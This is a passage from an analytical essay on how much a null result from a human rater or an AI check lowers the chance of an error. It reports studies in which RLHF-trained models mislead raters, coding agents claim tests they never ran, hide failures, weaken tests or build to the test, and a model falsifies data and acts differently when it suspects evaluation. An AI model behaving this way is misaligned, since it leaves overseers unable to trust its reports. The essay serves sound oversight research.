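|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Sensitivity of raters | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answers accepted | 61 | 82 | 85 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 34% | 22% | 53% |

In both cases sensitivity drops to 0.10 and approval rises by more than 20 points. But the share of accepted answers that are correct rises in the first case and falls below half in the second. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which case applies and needs another check to find out how many answers are right.

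Wen and colleagues trained models against such a check, and the models improved little or not at all, as in the last column. They also trained models on true correctness, using the full set of tests for programs and the known answers for stories. Those models became more accurate, and the raters' miss rate rose much less. When one of them was wrong about a story, its argument was usually unconvincing, because the training had not rewarded good arguments, and raters tended to say they were unsure. This comparison used only 160 of the 250 questions, but it is good evidence that the damage came from training against a weak check rather than from training itself.

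### Stories cut short

The most serious objection is that the model could rarely have answered the questions about the stories during training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story.

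A model in that position can learn to sound right but not to be right, and a reward model in that position can't penalize its errors. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, either A or B.

They then repaired the set-up for the general reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, gave both models the whole story, and had the model reason before it answered. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. This is the middle case in the table above, in which the model earns approval by correcting its errors. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, and that fall had been the sign of trouble in the original set-up. So either the newer model or the reasoning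 step was enough to prevent the fall, but they lacked the computing time to find out which.

According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, since real raters don't have time to read a long passage either. That is a fair reason to use a blind reward model, but a weak one for cutting the passage for the model that has to answer, because a developer who wants correct answers would let that model read the story. Their paper mentions neither choice and presents the result as a consequence of ordinary training practice.

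The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human half of the experiment. Their model is wrong less often, but they can't say whether raters would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors. In the programming task they found milder faults. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a cap of 384 tokens on each program may have led the model to write dense code that raters found hard to read.

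But Wen and colleagues made the reward for programs weak on purpose, not through a bug. They chose the two simplest tests to imitate what raters do, so the programming result still supports the narrower claim that training a model against a weak check makes the check weaker. The paper now provides little evidence that ordinary RLHF on a capable model misleads raters.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. A likely example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it was unreliable. It also cites an analysis of one of Anthropic's training sets, in which human judges were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Users who get an answer they already agree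 with have little reason to look for an error in it.

### Experts checking an AI's marks

More recent work measures miss rates without training the model against the people who check it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the ratings that a panel of three AI agents had given to teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

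The experts had a sensitivity of 0.44 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, so the likelihood ratio of an expert's acceptance is 0.56/0.90, or 0.62. If a quarter of the ratings are wrong, about 17% of those an expert accepts are still wrong. That is better than the raters of Wen's trained model did on the stories, but it is a weak check for people described as experts, especially since they were looking at numbers rather than arguments written to persuade them.

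These experts and Wen's raters had different tasks and judged different systems, so comparing their miss rates can't show a trend. Relying on people to sign off on AI output across the economy would require many more such measurements. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), which covers a randomised experiment on why experts miss AI's errors, quotes a researcher who complains that people in schools tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

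### When errors become rare

Wen and colleagues balanced their main sample so that half of the answers were wrong. A rater who checks a good model today may see one wrong answer in twenty or in a hundred, and people searching for rare things tend to miss them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, raised the problem for tasks such as finding knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments have found the same effect in searches for road hazards and skin lesions, and among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

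Screeners miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare, so sensitivity depends on the prior. Ignoring false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a null result rises from 0.07 when half of the items are bad to 0.30 when 1% are. If 1% are bad and a screener misses 30% of those, about one in every 330 items that pass is bad. Someone who applied the 7% miss rate measured on a half-and-half sample would expect one in 1,400. The passed items are still much safer than those in the half-and-half sample, where about one in 15 that passed was bad. But the check lowers the risk far less than the 7% miss rate implied. For the same reason, a miss rate from a balanced sample like Wen's may be too low for a model that seldom errs.

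Psychologists have proposed several causes:

- People give up sooner when they rarely find anything.
- They demand more before they call something a target.
- Their eyes are drawn less to things that look like the target.
- They get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button.

Searching less when errors are rare is partly reasonable, since each extra minute then finds fewer of them on average. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate in some financial summaries checked more of the figures when errors were more common, though according to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people.

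The test closest to AI work concerns people who label images for training AI. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. In blocks where the students knew that only 10% of the pictures showed blasts, they missed 51.1% of the blasts.

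Asking seven people and taking the majority view helped in most conditions but made misses more common in this one. If each person has a probability p of being right about a blast, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is below p whenever p is below one half. With p at 0.489, it is 0.484. Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share, just as adding hydrophones couldn't have detected flight 447's dead beacon.

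There seems to be no published test of the rare-target effect on people who review AI output. It may well occur there, because labelling cells and checking answers both involve long runs of judgements that nearly always end the same way. But a wrong step in an argument is a less definite target than a blast cell, and a reader who has to understand the argument can't check it as quickly as a screener checks a bag. The effect could be smaller or larger for text. Finding out would take an experiment that varies the share of wrong answers.

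Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect in visual search have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including filming the searchers, making them wait before they answer, and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Adding extra targets does help. Their volunteers searched for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had a T and told them afterwards where it was, and false alarms stayed rare.

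Epping and colleagues found something similar on a commercial labelling platform. One picture in five showed a blast. Workers missed fewer blasts when half of the practice pictures, on which they got feedback, showed one.

Planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. If the same holds for text, planting invented quotations would help raters spot invented quotations but do little to help them spot errors of logic. Planting is also not always the best use of a checker's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

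### How good did the rater think the check was?

Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that the answer was correct, on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but not how likely the check was to find an error. The experts in *EduPanel* reported how far they agreed with each rating, and some of Epping's workers gave a probability that a cell was a blast. All of these are judgements about the item after checking it, not estimates of the check's sensitivity.

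The source of a rater's confidence matters when a model changes. Suppose two raters each find nothing wrong and report 75% confidence. The first believes that three-quarters of the model's answers are right and that ten minutes of checking adds nothing. The second believes that half of the answers are right and that her check catches two-thirds of the errors, with no false alarms, so she also gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), or 75%. If training leaves the share of right answers unchanged but her check now catches only one-third of the errors, the first rater has nothing to correct. The second should now report 60%, but she won't unless somebody tells her that her check has become less sensitive.

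The confidence ratings in the programming study are hard to interpret even as measures of confidence. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. Answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would therefore expect to earn $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities.

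Asking raters for sensitivity is not difficult. The students who read James's reference letter gave estimates of a similar kind, and a rater could answer a question such as "Out of ten wrong programs like this one, how many would you have caught?" Comparing her answer with her record on planted errors would show whether she overrates her check.

That record is informative only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks in a model's internal activity for signs that its program is wrong. This kind of detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained model, whose errors nobody had planted, it did little better than guessing.

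## An AI that reports its own checks found nothing

Planted errors can show a rater how good her own check is, but often the AI does the checking and she only reads its report. For example, a *coding agent*, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own, finishes a task and writes "all tests pass", or a model reviews a document and reports that it found no problems. Both are reports of a null result, and they can mislead her even when the check is good.

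For a fault to reach the rater, the AI has to run the check, the check has to find the fault, and the AI has to pass the finding on. Let c be the probability that the AI runs the check, s the sensitivity of the check as before, and d the probability that the AI reports a fault its check has found. If any of these steps fails, she reads that nothing is wrong, so

P(report of no problems | F) = 1 − c × s × d

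With c = 0.9, s = 0.6 and d = 0.9, the report misses a fault with probability 0.51. A rater who ran the same check herself would miss it with probability 0.40. If there are no false alarms, a 30% probability of a fault falls to about 18% after the AI reports finding nothing, or to about 15% after the rater's own check finds nothing.

The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so an AI that runs the check half the time misses at least half of all faults, however good the check is and however honestly it reports. In the example, a perfectly honest and diligent AI would lower the miss rate only from 0.51 to 0.40, because the check is weak. A perfect check with the same c and d would lower it to 0.19.

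The formula needs the value of c for faulty work, which may be lower than the average. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. Faults occur in 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and the agent tests 95% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. It has tested about 78% of its work overall but only 66% of its faulty work.

### Checks the agent never ran

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) defines several ways in which an agent can pass an evaluation without earning it. Each lowers one term of the product:

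| What the agent does | Term it lowers |
|---|---|
| Claims to have run a command that it never ran, and invents the result | c |
| Notices that a command failed and presents it as a success | d |
| Sees the full test suite fail, then runs only a part that avoids the known failures | d |
| Weakens the tests, or adds tests that check nothing | s |

An agent can also mislead the rater without doing any of this. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, counts a coding agent as deceptive only if the record of its work shows that it knew of a failure, or of a check it had not run, and then wrote the opposite. If the agent saw only passing tests and said so, a failure that the evaluators' hidden tests later reveal is an ordinary mistake. This distinction is right for judging the agent's honesty, but it does not help the rater estimate the probability of a fault, because she reads "all tests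 pass" whether a weak test missed the fault or the agent concealed it.

Experiments that look for plain concealment have found little of it in some agents. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was given programming tasks made impossible by one test that contradicted the others. It did not hide a failure in any of 36 runs. In the 12 runs where it was instructed to report when the tests could not all pass, it always did. *Truthgate* gives a 95% upper bound of about 8% on the rate of hidden failures, which follows from the rule of three for 36 trials. But the tasks came from only six templates, so the runs were probably not independent, and the true bound is likely to be higher.

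Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared the final messages of 14 agent set-ups with the commands they had run. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed when it had run none, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two. Most set-ups never did, but zero in 18 runs is still compatible with a rate of up to 15%. The count also combines invented checks with silence, so it can't be split into c and d.

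OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often its models misrepresent their work on coding tasks, including by claiming checks they never ran. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke such behaviour and warns that the rates will not match those in normal use. A rater needs the rates in normal use as well as the ratio. Suppose every misrepresentation was a false claim to have run a check that detects 60% of faults. If the rates were 40% for Sol and 10% for Astra, a fault would go unreported 64% of the time with Sol and 46% with Astra. If the rates were 4% and 1%, the figures would be 42% and 41%, and the rater could ignore the difference.

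OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. Low-severity flags, which OpenAI typically applies to lapses such as overclaiming success, fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra. The monitor judged by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. If lapses had stayed as common, a 30% fall in the monitor's sensitivity would account for the whole drop in flags. Astra probably did improve, since it also did better on tests that look at its actions, but the drop in flags can't show by how much.

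A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. In some of the cases where Astra falsified labels, it repeated the false claim or withheld a correction when a person asked about it afterwards, so asking an AI whether it is sure may get the same answer again.

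### True reports of the wrong check

Records of real work show a different pattern from the laboratory tests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes where the developer objected. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

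That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections of all kinds became rarer. Part of the rise may have come from command-line sessions becoming more common late in the period, since misreporting makes up 26.7% of objections there and 20.4% in code editors. Within each setting, the rise was not statistically significant. These figures don't measure how often agents make false reports, because a developer who believes a false report does not object to it.

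Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, came closer to measuring a rate by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. They compared 435 reports with records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that was false or unsupported. Many of these claims have nothing to do with checks, so 37% is not the probability that "all tests pass" is untrue.

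Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 21 misreported the result of a check, and 13 misreported what the agent had done. In 56, the agent had made a real edit or run a real check but claimed a wider effect than that work established. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had run the test and reported it accurately, so c and d were both 1. But the test did not use the real program, so its sensitivity to this fault was zero.

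The largest group, with 110 claims, were statements that the work was complete when part of it was missing. In one case the user wanted dropdown menus for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, built the program successfully and wrote that all changes were in place, although the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. The successful build could not show that these controls had been left unchanged.

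These counts suggest that s is the weakest of the three terms in everyday use, but they may exaggerate its relative weakness. Users noticed the broken plugin because it hung in front of them. They are less likely to notice a warning that the agent left out, or a skipped check when the work happens to be sound. In one case that came to light, the agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, filtered the output down to lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the "Checked" line can appear alongside warnings. The filter may have removed the finding before the agent could read it, which lowers d without any intention to deceive.

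Reports also leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched final reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that a report mentions about one action in eleven. Much of the rest is presumably routine, such as opening files. But before a rater can infer from an agent's silence that it skipped the integration tests, the rater has to know that the agent would have mentioned them if it had run them. Similarly, a reader of James's reference has to know that his teacher would have praised his maths if it were good.

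### A second AI compares the report with the log

The software that runs an agent, rather than the agent itself, logs each command as the agent issues it. Comparing the agent's report with this log could therefore expose invented checks and concealed failures. Few raters will read hundreds of commands, so researchers have tried having another model make the comparison.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that runs on GPT-6 Astra and checks for the kinds of unfaithful claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. When asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, Astra caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Of the claims not flagged, 3.3% were unfaithful with the full detector and 9.8% with the simple question. The researchers acknowledge that the detector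 and the human annotations may share some errors. If they do, the 3.3% and 9.8% figures are too low.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They used it to decide whether the log supported a claim when simple matching rules could not. On 99 such claims, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a human coder found unsupported and rejected seven of the 36 that the coder found supported. The likelihood ratio of its approval is 0.59/0.81, or about 0.73, so when it approves a claim, the odds that the claim is unsupported fall by only about a quarter. They reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The two results are not directly comparable, because the smaller model saw only the claims that were hard to match. But they show that when a second AI checks a report and finds no problems, that is also a null result, and somebody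 has to measure how sensitive the check is.

Even a perfect comparison of the agent's report with the log would mainly repair c and d. It can show that the agent ran 40 tests and that all 40 passed, and it may show that the agent claimed more than those tests support. It can't reveal a bug that the tests missed and the report didn't mention.

### Planted errors in real papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured s for AI reviewers by planting 357 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The errors were misrepresented citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general faults such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. They ranged from subtle to blatant, and each altered copy usually contained four errors.

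They tested twelve reviewers. One was their own system, Skepthical, which has to fetch the cited papers and check numbers by running code. Another was Claude Code, which they tested once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table lists some of the reviewers and the percentage of planted errors each found.

| Field and reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
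|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Claude Code, short request | 9 | 42 | 19 | 44 | 29 |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Machine learning: Claude Code, short request | 16 | 42 | 24 | 56 | 34 |
| Machine learning: Claude Code, detailed instructions | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 |
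| Machine learning: GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53 | 91 | 78 | 84 | 77 |

A report of "no problems found" is stronger evidence against some errors than others, because an AI detects some kinds more reliably. Suppose an astrophysics paper has a 30% chance of containing a wrong number and a 30% chance of misrepresenting a source. If GPT-5.5 reports neither, and false alarms are negligible, the chance of a wrong number falls to about 8%, but the chance of a misrepresented source falls only to 26%. The same model was much better at checking citations in machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models already know that literature, so they can often recognise a misquotation without opening the source.

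The two rows for Claude Code show how much can depend on c. The model, tools and access to papers were the same in both. In the astrophysics runs that the researchers examined, the agent with the short request read the paper and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims, and its detection rate doubled. It fetched no cited papers in either case, though it could have. Both versions could truthfully have written "I reviewed this paper", so a rater would need to know what the review consisted of.

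Zubeldia and colleagues also report false positives, which they define as the share of a reviewer's objections to unaltered papers that their judges considered clearly false. The false alarm rate a is different, because it is the share of sound papers that draw an objection. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges considered only about three of the 106 clearly false. Real papers evidently contain plenty to object to, so a reviewer that found nothing at all in one would deserve suspicion.

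Planted errors like these may not resemble real mistakes. The audit also covers only 30 short papers, and other language models judged whether a reviewer had found each error. A human checked their judgments on only one paper.

### An AI that checks its own work

The reviewers in that audit had not written the papers. An AI that checks its own work might be worse at finding mistakes, either because it is lenient towards itself or because whatever caused a mistake also keeps the AI from noticing it.

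Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested whether models judge their own answers leniently. They altered one fact in each of a set of source passages and had three models answer questions from the altered versions. In a passage about the basketball player Caitlin Clark, for example, they changed the rise in league attendance from 48% to 35%. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told about the alterations. When an answer repeated the false claim, the judges caught it 85% of the time. A model was about as likely to catch the error in its own answer as the other two models were. The difference was half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

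This is good evidence against leniency but little evidence about the other danger, that author and judge share the cause of a mistake. Here they did not, because the error came from the altered passage and the judge had the correct one. An agent that misunderstands a request still misunderstands it when it reviews its own work.

Tests that a model writes for its own code can repeat the mistakes in that code. Suppose the request is that children under 12 travel free, and the model takes this to include 12-year-olds. It writes a program that lets a 12-year-old travel free and a test that expects the same result. The program passes despite the mistake, and if somebody fixed it, the test would wrongly fail the corrected program.

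*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a study of four coding agents that confirmed 13 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. In one case, the agent reported that its only test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests that the researchers ran afterwards. Agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps in the study's main set, as the task required, but a search for tampering found no case where an agent had marked a test to be skipped. These agents wrote tests that missed faults more often than they disabled tests that would have found them.

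Agents also usually repair what their tests find, which changes what "all tests pass" means. Suppose 30 of 100 programs start out faulty, 18 through slips and 12 through misunderstandings. The agent's own tests catch 80% of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, and it repairs everything they catch. About 16 programs are still faulty at the end, but the agent reports "all tests pass" for all 100. That report has a likelihood ratio of 1 for finished programs, because good and faulty ones both receive it. The testing was still worthwhile, since it nearly halved the number of faulty programs. But the rater's confidence has to come from the agent's past record, which shows her that it tests and repairs its work. More tests of the same kind could reduce the 16 only to 12, because they would all share the agent's misunderstandings, a common failure like flight 447's dead beacons.

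Tests written by somebody else avoid this problem, provided the agent does not work towards them. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports on agents that were asked to build a software library and given the tests to run as they worked. They passed the tests by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, while the library itself was missing or unused. Without the tests, the agents built too little of the library. Tests that would otherwise have detected an unfinished library failed to do so once the agents could work towards them.

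### What the report would have to state

The studies of coding agents described here did not test how much a reassuring report changes people's decisions. The nearest evidence comes from user studies that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite. In one set of three studies, people found plain logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In interviews, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review. People who work this way will often accept the report's conclusion, but measuring how often would take an experiment. One could give raters the same work with and without the sentence "no issues found" and count how many faulty items they approve in each case.

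Yang and colleagues propose that a report should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. For the plugin, that would have meant reporting that it started with a mock client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, since an agent can do that by claiming almost nothing. They have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

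These items give the rater what she needs for c and d, particularly if the record comes from the software that runs the agent. Better still, that software can run the tests itself, as in *Truthgate*, where the host program re-ran the original tests on the finished code. She then doesn't have to take the agent's word for those tests, and in the example at the start the miss rate falls from 0.51 to 0.40. She can see where s is zero from what remains unverified.

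To estimate the rest of s, she needs to know what share of planted errors the checks catch, which Yang and colleagues' list does not include. She can't use the agent's own confidence instead. Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Suppose an agent has changed a shop's checkout page and moved its customer database to a new format. The rater puts the chance of a bug at 20% in the checkout page and 10% in the database move. She can't tell from a report of "all tests pass" how far to lower either estimate. A better report would link to the test log and state that no test covers the database and that the tests caught 24 of 30 bugs planted in the checkout page. If false alarms are rare, the chance of a bug in the checkout page falls to about 5%, while the chance for the database stays at 10%. The chance of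 at least one bug falls from 28% to 14%, and most of the remaining risk is in the database, so she should check the database herself before approving the work.
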